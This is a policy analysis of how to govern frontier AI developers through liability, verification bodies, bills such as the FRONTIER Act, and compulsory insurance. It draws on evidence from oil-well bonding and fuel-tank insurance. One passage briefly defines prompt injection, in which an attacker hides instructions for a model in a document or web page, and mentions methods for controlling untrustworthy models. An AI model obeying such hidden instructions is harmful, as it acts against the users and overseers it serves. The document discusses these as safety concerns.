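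Companies don't need advance approval for these plans, but inspectors can read the plans and records and take their own samples. A company breaks the rules if its plan is inadequate or it ships contaminated food. The United States adopted similar rules for factories that handle dangerous chemicals after an accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984.

Coglianese and Lazer conclude that management-based regulation can work well when companies differ from one another and officials have trouble monitoring their results. It leaves decisions to the people who know most about the hazards, and those people may be more willing to follow rules they wrote. But nobody can say precisely what good management is, so officials have to get much more involved in how a company works than under other kinds of rules.

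Coglianese and Crum apply this argument to AI. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which work only if the builder knows where the road will go, and management duties to a leash, which lets a dog explore as long as somebody holds on. They want developers to monitor their systems throughout training, testing and use. This would leave room for new uses of AI and let developers respond to a new danger without waiting for a new rule.

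One of their own examples shows how a leash can fail. In 2018 a self-driving car struck and killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not work out what she was. The company had put a human driver in the car to oversee the system and take over if needed, but the driver was allegedly watching television on her phone.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the main American example of management-based regulation for frontier AI. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not set a maximum level of risk or require an outside audit.

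Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, which gives developers little reason to keep their promises. Suppose a higher-harm developer in the running example published a framework promising to spend the ideal $5 billion on care. Breaking that promise would save it 5,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation. It could also avoid the penalty by promising less, since the law mostly holds developers to their own plans. Publishing a framework still puts some pressure on developers, because customers, journalists and courts can compare what a company promised with what it did.

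In the running example, a duty to plan would change nothing by itself, because each developer already knows its own risk and planning gives it no new reason to spend money on reducing that risk. Real developers know much less about their own risks, so a rule that makes them look for dangers could prevent some harm even with weak penalties. Such a rule also addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from looking. But a developer that finds a danger to strangers still needs a reason to fix it.

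### Regulatory markets

Rules about results and rules about plans both require someone to judge the developer, and officials may lack the skill to do so. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private companies to do the regulating. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into workable rules, while industry bodies that have the knowledge do not answer to voters. When their paper came out, Clark worked at Anthropic and Hadfield had a position at OpenAI, and such a system would regulate both companies.

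In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that they can achieve it. The government then requires each company to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can set detailed rules, check compliance and impose penalties. A regulator of banks might build software that automatically samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better tools of this kind, which they think governments are unlikely to build. A private regulator could also obtain licences in many countries, so a developer would not need a different regulator in each.

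Most of Hadfield and Clark's examples involve frequent events, such as fraud or car accidents. A government can count these and see which private regulator gets good results. Catastrophes are too rare for this, so the government would have to judge the regulators by their methods, which requires some of the expertise it wanted the regulators to supply. Hadfield and Clark do not claim that regulatory markets would work in all circumstances.

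Ball proposes a voluntary version for frontier developers. The government would authorise several private bodies with different methods, and a developer could choose to be certified by one of them. To qualify, the developer would have to meet a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires. In return, it would be protected from tort lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models, but it would still be subject to other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection. Ball limits the benefit to tort law because he is mainly concerned with physical harm and property loss.

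Certification is voluntary, so developers will seek it only if it is worth more to them than it costs. A developer that expects few successful lawsuits will not pay much for protection from them. Ball's scheme therefore depends on a tort system strong enough to worry developers, but it also removes part of the liability that worries them. It makes society safer only if the certifiers' requirements prevent more harm than the lawsuits it blocks would have.

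### Laws, bills and voluntary commitments

A private body that checks developers in this way is usually called an independent verification organisation (IVO). Fathom, a nonprofit that employed Ball when he wrote his paper, turned the idea into model legislation and backed California's SB 813, which would have protected developers from tort liability if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state attorney general had accredited. Weil reports that the bill failed in the 2026 session, that Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme and that Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

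| Scheme | Who checks developers | What developers gain | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Private bodies accredited by the attorney general | A shield from tort liability | Failed |
| Connecticut pilot | Up to five IVOs approved by the state | Some help in court | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department | Compliance with a legal duty | Before Congress |
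| White House accord | Outside auditors or evaluators | No legal benefit | Voluntary commitment |

The FRONTIER Act would require every large frontier developer to have an annual outside audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor's pay could not depend on the result, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other. The very largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether their safety measures were good enough.

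An IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain to the IVO how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would then have a week to give its opinion of the plan. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report this within seven days. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

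The bill's overall goal is for developers to reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. This is a kind of performance standard, but it can be weak. Suppose a higher-harm developer in the running example produces models worth 40 to society. If it takes no care, the expected harm is 36, so the benefits already outweigh the risk. Read literally, the standard would require no precautions, even though spending 5 would prevent 30 of expected harm. A better standard would also require any precaution that prevents more harm than it costs.

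The bill also has clearer rules for reporting problems than for fixing them. Its fines apply to developers that fail to hire an IVO, give it access or submit reports. Regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances, but the bill does not specify which. Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make developers fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

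Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. In September, its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. By December 1, the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would add audits of AI systems that help build better AI with little human involvement.

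Rep. Lori Trahan's office listed SB 53 among the laws the July bill was meant to displace, but the rewritten bill would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. If no version becomes law before the new Congress meets in January, the bill will have to be reintroduced.

The White House accord of September 2026 has moved faster because it needs no legislation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each of the six companies promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check its controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the work. The accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will develop standards together.

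On December 3, the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the internal controls that auditors should expect to find are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

### The comparison with credit-rating agencies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold complicated securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. An agency that gave low ratings risked losing business to a more generous competitor, and many securities with excellent ratings turned out to be very risky. Weil argues that IVOs would face the same pressure. A developer would choose and pay its IVO, which would have a reason to be lenient to keep the client. Competition, which is supposed to improve verification, could then make it worse.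 A liability shield would add to the problem by giving developers a reason to do only what earned the shield, instead of taking every precaution worth its cost.

The pressure could be even stronger in AI than in finance. Rating agencies had many clients, but only a few developers are large enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act. An IVO that lost one of them might lose much of its income.

Advocates reply that the government can revoke the licence of an IVO that is too lenient. The FRONTIER Act would require this if models approved by an IVO fell short of the bill's safety goal, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Officials would also write rules on conflicts of interest and could order a further assessment to check an IVO's findings. Fathom argues that verifiers competing under one public standard can keep improving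 their methods, while a test written into law cannot change. Fathom is not neutral, since it has promoted the idea for years, but it says it accepts no donations from corporations, including frontier developers.

Weil answers that officials need considerable expertise to tell a lenient IVO from a good one, and that a government with this expertise would have less reason to hire IVOs. He overstates the problem somewhat. Comparing two expert reports on the same model is easier than writing either, and a few capable officials could do it for a handful of developers. But they would lack the most useful evidence, because an IVO that misses a 4% chance of disaster will usually look as competent as one that finds it, at least for the first several years.

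The advocates' favourite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, a private company that has tested electrical products for more than a century. Manufacturers pay for its tests, yet people still trust its mark. Weil's explanation is that people who buy a toaster are also the ones it might burn, so they want an honest test and manufacturers have a reason to pay for one. The strangers whom frontier AI might harm can't reward a developer for choosing a strict IVO. The laboratory also began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when it approved something dangerous.

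IVOs would have no such money at stake under the FRONTIER Act. The bill would protect them from lawsuits over any catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, except when their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without that protection, a small testing company might refuse the work, because it could never pay for a catastrophe. But the protection leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for carelessness. The government could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning IVOs to developers and paying the IVOs from a common levy, so that a lenient IVO would not win more business. Weil would instead give the job to insurers, who would have to pay when they misjudged a risk.

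## Compulsory liability insurance

Requiring frontier developers to buy liability insurance would give an outside insurer a financial reason to judge their precautions accurately before anyone is hurt.

### How a mandate works on a developer that could not pay

Suppose a developer has $100 billion and could cause a disaster costing $900 billion. Its owners would lose everything they had invested whether or not it was insured against the other $800 billion. Such insurance would benefit only the victims, so the developer has no reason to buy it. The head of Testudo, a company that insures AI risks, did say in Hindustan Times that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars' worth of cover if anyone sold it. But that amount would mostly protect the developers' own money.

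Now suppose the law requires the developer, as a condition of operating, to have $300 billion of insurance for losses above the $100 billion it can pay itself. An insurer estimates a 2% chance of the disaster. It expects to pay 2% of $300 billion, or $6 billion, so it charges at least that much. The developer then improves its security and halves the risk. If the insurer can see the improvement, its expected payout falls to $3 billion, and it can cut the premium by $3 billion. The developer gets this saving even though its owners still have only $100 billion to lose.

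Through the premium, the developer must pay now for part of a loss that it could never cover itself. This gives it a reason to take more care only if the insurer can observe how careful it is and adjusts the premium accordingly. If the insurer charges $6 billion whatever the developer does, the premium is a fixed cost.

A mandate also depends on tort law, because an insurer pays what its customer owes and so bases premiums on the customer's expected liability rather than on the harm the customer might cause. If a law made developers immune from lawsuits, insurers would expect to pay nothing and would have no reason to inspect anyone. The same applies to harm that nobody can trace to a developer. Trout accepts that insurance will always work poorly for harms that are spread thinly over many people, appear decades later or have no clear cause.

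Insurers can also reduce their payouts without reducing harm. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped outside investigators from telling hacked companies what they had found, because the findings might have been evidence of negligence. Trout recommends disclosure duties and strict liability, which would reduce the incentive to hide negligence.

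### The insurer's tools

An insurer can base premiums on how much compute a developer uses, how the developer's models perform in safety tests and how widely customers use them. Trout notes that testers can attack a working AI system quite cheaply to find its weaknesses, which they can't do with a nuclear reactor. When the evidence is unclear, insurers charge extra. Weil sees this as an advantage, because developers could lower their premiums by making their models easier to evaluate.

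An insurer can also require the developer to bear part of each loss, called a retention. The developer then has its own money at stake, so it has some reason to be careful even when the insurer isn't monitoring it.

Insurers can also sell cover only to developers that take certain precautions. Many cyber insurers require customers to use multi-factor authentication, for example. An AI insurer could require defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for a model in a document or web page. Insurers need less knowledge to set these conditions than to set prices, because they have to know that a precaution is worthwhile, but not exactly how much it reduces the risk.

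While a policy is in force, the insurer can inspect the developer and demand changes. It can also refuse to pay if the developer broke the terms. That threat encourages care, but it works poorly under a mandate, because if the developer is bankrupt, its victims would then receive nothing from the insurer either. An insurer's strongest tool is to refuse cover altogether. Under a mandate, this could force a company to close, rather than just leave it uninsured as in a voluntary market.

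Finally, insurers can pay for safety research. Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* gives the example of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers founded in 1959 and which developed crash ratings for cars. Insurers benefit from this work because once they have sold a policy, they save money on every accident that doesn't happen. The main obstacle is that competitors can copy a successful precaution and offer the safer customers a lower price. An insurer that covers a whole industry doesn't have this problem. A mandate also prevents customers from dropping their insurance once they have become safer.

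### The net regulatory effect

Insurance tends to make people less careful, so its defenders have to show that insurers more than make up for this. Trout (2025) says that insurance has a net regulatory effect if a developer takes better care with it than without it. He starts from the care a developer would take if courts and markets worked perfectly. Real care is often lower, for example because developers are racing each other. Insurance lowers it further through moral hazard, especially if the policy limit is high, while the insurer's prices, conditions and inspections raise it again.

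Insurance can therefore improve care only where something has already distorted it. Trout expects insurance to help most with large accidents that harm strangers, because market pressure does the least to prevent them.

In 2024, Trout treated inability to pay as the main reason developers would take too little care. By 2025 he had concluded, to his surprise, that other problems matter at least as much. The $20 billion or so that private insurers might cover adds little to what the largest developers could already lose. Even if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion or $80 billion in cash in case of a major accident, he doubts, based only on intuition, that their chief executives would behave very differently.

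Rivalry also gives developers a reason to neglect safety. Trout points out that a fair premium would not change this by itself, because the developer would face the same costs and benefits as before. But an insurer that covers several rivals has no stake in which of them wins. It can require the same precautions from all of them, so that none falls behind by taking them. Trout expects this to create a minimum level of safety, though not the ideal level.

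Rivalry also discourages safety research, because the developer that pays for it shares the benefits with its competitors. An insurer of the whole industry would save money whenever any of its customers used the results. Trout thinks such an insurer might fund tests for dangerous abilities or methods of controlling untrustworthy models, but he does not expect it to fund completely new ways of building AI that are irrelevant to its customers' existing products.

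Developers also share a reputation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania turned the public and regulators against the whole American nuclear industry. An AI disaster could do the same to AI developers, but each would prefer the others to pay for preventing it. An insurer can make all of them contribute.

The last problem is overconfidence among AI developers. Frontier AI is a young industry with many startups, and their investors reward them for taking large gambles. Established insurers have survived many disasters, and regulators require them to hold reserves for rare ones. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to be 99.5% confident of surviving a year of reasonably foreseeable losses. Insurers have no experience of AI catastrophes either, but they have the advantage of being required to plan for rare disasters.

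These arguments support having a single specialised insurer for all frontier developers. But under a negligence standard, such an insurer might discourage safety improvements. Courts judge reasonable care largely by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covered everyone could reduce its payouts by keeping industry standards low. It would make the worst developers catch up but might deter the best from going further. This is one reason Trout would combine an insurance mandate with strict liability.

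### The result in the running example

In the running example, suppose courts apply strict liability, every victim sues and wins, and each developer must carry $300 billion of insurance above a retention of $100 billion.

A lower-harm developer can cause harm of only 100, which falls entirely within the retention. Its fair premium is zero, and it spends the ideal 1 on care, as it would under tort law alone. A higher-harm developer has assets of 100 at risk and must also pay for the insurer's exposure of 300. If the insurer observes its care and prices accordingly, the developer behaves as if a disaster would cost it 400. It spends √(0.04 × 400) − 1 = 3, which lowers the probability of a disaster to 1% and its premium to 3. Its social cost is 3 + 9 = 12, so the average is:

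(5 × 3 + 3 × 12) / 8 = 6.375

| Insurance | Care by higher-harm developers | Their social cost | Average social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 300 above a retention of 100, flat price | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 300 above a retention of 100, priced on care | 3 | 12 | 6.375 |
| 800 above a retention of 100, priced on care | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Full cover with no retention, flat price | 0 | 36 | 16 |

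The average of 6.375 is better than the 7 under the best uniform care requirement, and slightly better than the 6.625 under a performance standard with a perfect test. Insurance makes higher-harm developers spend 3, as the uniform requirement does, but doesn't make lower-harm developers spend more than they should. The advantage over the uniform requirement would disappear if insurers spent over $625 million more per developer on checking care than the regulator did.

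If the price is flat, insurance that covers only losses beyond a developer's assets leaves the developer taking as much care as it would under tort law alone, because it could never have paid for those losses itself. Full cover at a flat price removes even a developer's fear of losing its own assets, so neither kind of developer takes any care. Weil's proposal avoids this because cover begins only after a developer has used up its assets.

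The insurer doesn't have to observe care perfectly. If the premium fell only half as fast as the expected payout, the average would be about 6.95, still just below 7. It matters more that harm leads to payment. The average would be 7.5 if only half of all harms led to payment, and 9.6 if only a quarter did. With no liability at all, nobody would take any care, and the average would be 16 whether or not developers were insured.

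The cover of 300 is the least realistic number in the example. If cover were only 20, the average would be about 8.5, which supports Trout's conclusion that private insurance can do little about the largest developers' inability to pay. The example so far leaves out the other problems he thinks insurers could correct.

### Minimum assets, captives and overconfidence

A government could instead require each developer to hold enough assets to pay damages itself. In the running example, minimum assets of 400 would also lead higher-harm developers to spend 3, and the average would again be 6.375. Nobody would have to observe their care, because their own money would be at stake. But each developer would have to raise another 300 or stop operating. An insurer can use the same capital to back several developers, provided they are unlikely to cause disasters at the same time.

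Economic theory does not clearly favour either compulsory insurance or minimum asset requirements. According to Trout's summary of the research, Shavell's 2005 paper on minimum assets suggests asset requirements may work better when companies mainly control the probability of an accident, while a 2019 paper by Kim and Koh suggests insurance may work better when companies mainly control the size of an accident. A frontier developer controls both, since it can test a model before release and prepare to shut it down quickly.

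Two other economists, Evans and Gilpatric, prefer a minimum asset requirement for companies in financial trouble. Such a company may neglect safety because it is more worried about running out of money than about being sued. Trout replies that forbidding companies to operate below a certain level of assets brings more of them close to failure and does nothing about rivalry.

The difference between the two rules is clearer when developers are overconfident. Suppose every developer in the running example believes the risk of a disaster is a quarter of its real size, but insurers judge it correctly.

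| Regime | Average social cost if developers judge risk correctly | Average social cost if they are overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits alone | 9 | 16 |
| Minimum assets of 400 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| Cover of 20 above a retention of 100, priced on care | 8.5 | 12.7 |
| Cover of 300 above a retention of 100, priced on care | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Required care of 3 | 7 | 7 |

A minimum-asset requirement gives an overconfident developer more to lose, but the developer still doesn't expect to lose it, whereas the premium for compulsory insurance reflects the insurer's estimate of the risk. This supports Trout's view that insurance can help even when developers' inability to pay is not the main problem. Cover of 20 reduces the average by 0.5 when developers judge the risk correctly and by 3.3 when they are overconfident.

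Yet the uniform care requirement now does slightly better than cover of 300, because it doesn't depend on what developers believe. The retention helps when insurers can't observe how much care a developer takes, but in this case it also leaves part of the risk to the developer's own poor judgement.

A captive is an insurer owned by the single company it insures. Like a minimum asset rule, it may ensure there is enough money to pay victims, but it has little reason to challenge its owner's view of the risk. Google and Microsoft already use captives. Trout would not let developers use them to meet an insurance mandate.

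### A narrow mandate or a broad one

Trout compares two designs:

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small ones | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Can insurers exclude catastrophes? | Yes | No |
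| Can captives provide the cover? | Yes | No |
| Insurer's financial strength rating | No minimum | A or better |

Trout expects several insurers to compete under the broad mandate. They would charge too little to win business and collect data on losses, and would wait for claims before studying the risk closely. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, and insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. The mandate would make it clearer who was insured for what but would prevent little harm.

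The narrow mandate would concentrate a large risk on a few customers, so an insurer could not safely wait for losses before studying it. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million already get much more attention than others. Trout would also require the insurer to search systematically for new dangers, because insurers price uncertain risks better when they are aware of them. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, proposes a similar exercise for the most severe AI risks, modelled on the American government's long-standing requirement that insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks.

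The main difficulty is the limited supply of insurance. Based on his conversations with insurers, Trout expects cover of up to a few hundred million dollars to cost about 6–10% of the policy limit each year, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance. At that price, $300 million of cover would cost $18–30 million a year, which a frontier developer could easily afford. He expects insurers to stop offering cover much above $500 million. Anthropic has warned investors that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

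If the market failed in this way, Trout would have the government threaten to create a joint underwriting association, a pool like American Nuclear Insurers through which insurers share a risk that none wants to take alone. He would prefer developers to respond by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures.

Trout is right that the narrow mandate would change more than the broad one. But in the running example, if developers judged the risk correctly, cover of 2 would lower the average cost only from 9 to about 8.9. A $2 billion mandate would therefore do very little about developers' inability to pay. To justify it, Trout has to rely on the insurer's conditions, research and independent judgement.

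*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes dividing losses differently from Trout's plan. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover frequent smaller losses, and the federal government would reinsure extreme ones. This may be easier to finance, but developers would pool the losses that Trout thinks least need intervention.

### Insurers in the verifier's role

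Weil's July 2026 proposal starts from the conflict of interest that arises when developers choose and pay their own verifiers. Developers would also choose and pay their insurers, but an insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the resulting claims. Insurers could employ the same experts as an independent verification organisation or hire an outside firm to do the tests. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Unlike some verification schemes, the proposal would not protect developers from lawsuits.

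A policy would cover everything a developer does and would normally last a year. The insurer would handle ordinary model updates through its regular monitoring. It would reassess the developer before a new frontier training run, when the developer decided to publish a model it had previously kept on its own servers, or when a model showed abilities beyond those already tested. This arrangement should keep up with new models better than a rule that officials revise once a year.

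Weil limits the insurer's role to losses that private capital can pay for. For an extreme catastrophe, the insurer would be judgment-proof too, and would have little more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. He also argues that better security and containment would reduce both ordinary losses and catastrophes. This is probably true of many precautions, but not all.

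He says the government could oversee this system without AI expertise of its own. That is plausible for checking insurers' finances. But officials would need some idea of how much harm a developer could cause to set a sensible minimum level of cover, and considerable expertise to oversee the risks that insurers exclude.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't tie verification to insurance, but Weil says that an amendment could do so.

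### A mutual owned by the developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes that frontier developers insure one another through a mutual. The mutual would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared research.

Under the mutual described in Trout's January 2026 essay, developers would pay premiums based on their risk and level of activity, and no single member would control the board. Developers already employ most of the people who understand frontier models, so the mutual could assess risk with expertise that ordinary insurers lack. Nuclear plant owners have a similar arrangement. To buy cover from their mutual, they must belong to an industry body that inspects their plants, and its findings affect their premiums.

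Suppose eight developers from the running example formed a mutual that insured each of them for 300. A disaster at one would cost each of the other seven about 43, or nearly half its assets, so they would have a strong reason to inspect one another. But a second disaster soon afterwards could exhaust the mutual. Frontier developers use similar methods, so a weakness in one company's models may well exist in another's.

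Members might also agree to be lenient with one another. Trout relies on the financial strength rating to keep them from setting premiums too low, but a rating agency would notice this only if it understood AI risk. A mutual could also make membership expensive or impose conditions that large developers can meet easily and new rivals can't. Trout says it could not arbitrarily refuse members, because American law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules but not from the ban on boycotts.

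Developers may not form a mutual without pressure. Oxford Law Blogs suggests that joint liability for one another's catastrophes might push them to form one, and notes that many large American law firms insure themselves through mutuals. Trout is less hopeful, because nuclear plant owners formed an effective mutual only after Three Mile Island, even though a 1975 law already made them share the cost of a major accident after it happened.

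Kvist and Dattani, like Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Kvist co-founded. The company has backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market and could gain from a mandate or from wider use of its safety standards. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it is a reason for caution about their predictions of how well insurers would perform, especially since few others have studied this proposal.

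### The power a mandate would give insurers

A successful insurance scheme might weaken public regulation, because the government might never learn to regulate AI itself if insurers employed the experts and collected the data. Trout takes this concern seriously but thinks that insurance and regulation can support each other. Insurers can try out safety measures that governments later require, as happened with car airbags, and the threat of regulation can discourage insurers from letting their standards slip. But that threat is credible only if officials understand AI well enough to take over. Governments should therefore develop their own expertise even if insurers do most of the checking.

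An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that insurance assumes harm can be paid for afterwards, and that only licensing, testing before release and the power to stop an activity will work for a catastrophe that nobody could compensate. The article overlooks how premiums affect the care taken before any harm occurs. However, a premium reflects only what the insurer might have to pay, so it gives the insured no extra reason to prevent harm above the policy limit.

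Insurers might also lobby against broader liability, since it would increase their payouts. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, that courts in many places award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American tort reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little sign that the insurance lobby had much influence. These replies are less convincing for a mutual, because it would represent the interests of both the insurer and the developers, and a handful of wealthy companies could organise easily.

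Compulsory insurance would also give insurers power over who may develop AI and how. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* suggests insurers could end up deciding how much autonomy businesses give their AI systems. Weil answers that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, the system is working as intended.

That is true if the premium is fair. In the running example, a higher-harm developer with cover of 300 spends 3 on care, pays a premium of 3 and expects to lose 1 from its own assets. Its private costs total 7, while its social cost is 12. A fair premium would therefore drive out only developers that earn too little to cover even part of the risk they create. It could still force out a useful developer whose work mostly benefits other people.

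The case for compulsory insurance is weaker when insurers refuse cover because they lack capital or do not understand the risk, since even a safe developer would then have to stop. A joint underwriting association that had to cover every frontier developer would solve this problem, but it could not refuse the most dangerous ones, so the government would need another way to stop them.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers know enough to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, which they would need to do to base premiums on care. Trout replies that even a crude premium based on a company's size and the scale of its operations would discourage excessive activity. The running example can't show this benefit because it holds the level of activity fixed. A developer that paid an extra $50 million in premiums for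 each large training run would have a reason to do fewer runs, but no additional reason to make each one safer.

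## Evidence on whether insurance reduces harm

Other industries offer some evidence on whether insurers would make frontier developers safer. The best studies compare companies or states affected by a change in insurance rules with similar ones that were not. This comparison helps researchers tell whether a fall in accidents was due to the change or to something else.

### Oil and gas wells in Texas

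An oil company that goes bankrupt can leave behind wells it should have sealed. These "orphan" wells can leak methane and contaminate groundwater, and sealing one typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to the NBER research summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. In 2001 Texas passed a law that required every oil and gas producer to hold a bond or similar cover. A bond is an outside guarantor's promise to pay if the company does not. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that the price of this cover depended on a company's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs.

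The rule took effect in March 2002, but each company had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose theirs. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used this timing to separate the effect of the rule from changes in the rest of the industry. For example, Boomhower could compare the output of companies that already needed a bond with that of companies that did not yet need one.

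Many small producers left the industry when the rule took effect. About 15% of established producers left that year, compared with 7% to 9% in each of the previous four years. Among the smallest fifth of companies, the share rose from about 17% to 28%, while among the largest fifth it stayed at 7%. The rule also cut output by about 5% among the smallest four-fifths of companies once they became subject to it. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

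Environmental damage fell as well, according to the article's *Online Appendix*:

| Outcome | Change | Period compared |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan wells per site, among departing companies | −65% | Three years before and after March 2003 |
| Violations of water protection rules per site | −25% | Three years before and after June 2001 |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from wells) per active drilling rig | −69% | Five years before and after June 2001 |

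Before the rule, departing companies left about 16 orphan wells a month. Afterwards they left about three.

These are mostly before-and-after comparisons, so something else could have caused the changes. Boomhower checked every other rule that the Texas regulator introduced or amended in 2001 and 2002 and found that most were procedural, such as one allowing drilling permits to be filed electronically. He also used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison group, which reduced the estimated fall in blowouts to 51%. The remaining fall makes a nationwide cause unlikely.

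The result for blowouts is the least secure. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, and he dated the change from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before companies had to comply. Companies may have prepared early, but the gap makes other explanations more plausible. The result for orphan wells is more convincing because the fall was concentrated among small companies, which were most able to escape their debts through bankruptcy.

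The rule did not solve the problem permanently. By April 2026 Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's Orphaned Well Count Continues to Grow*. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that companies' bonds had covered only a sixth of the state's clean-up costs in 2015. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman) found that companies often sell wells that earn little to companies with lower revenues, and that wells are less likely to be sealed after a sale. An AI developer might similarly move a risky model into a subsidiary with few assets, so an insurance mandate would have to prevent this.

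Boomhower's study of oil and gas drillers is good evidence that mandatory insurance can restrain companies that could not otherwise pay for the harm they cause. The requirement worked partly by driving the worst of these companies out of business. Violations by large drillers barely changed. Frontier AI developers could pay for a $10 million accident, as large drillers could, but like small drillers they could not pay for one that costs $900 billion.

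### Underground fuel tanks

A change in Michigan tested whether the way insurers set prices matters. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required petrol stations and other owners of underground fuel tanks to show they can pay to clean up leaks and compensate anyone harmed. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a public fund to cover these costs, financed mainly by a fuel tax. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new or rusting.

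By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

Private insurers charged much more for dangerous tanks. One major insurer's basic annual premium ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank over 35 years old. A past leak added 10–20%. At these prices, a station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 by replacing them a year sooner, while an owner who relied on a public fund saved nothing by doing so.

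Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after the switch:

| State | Cover from July 1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, priced on risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | −60.6% |
| Illinois | Public, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46.2% |
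| Indiana | Public, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49.0% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules were phasing out old tanks. But Michigan's annual rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

That estimate may be too high. Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so the federal rules alone may have prevented more leaks there. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have ended at about 3.5 instead of 2.56. On that assumption, private insurance still prevented about 2,000 leaks, a reduction of about a quarter.

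About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout. These sites cut the number of tanks they used by 16%, while similar sites in Illinois made almost no change. The other half came from which sites closed, because owners closed sites at nearly the same rate in both states, but Michigan owners closed more of the leak-prone ones.

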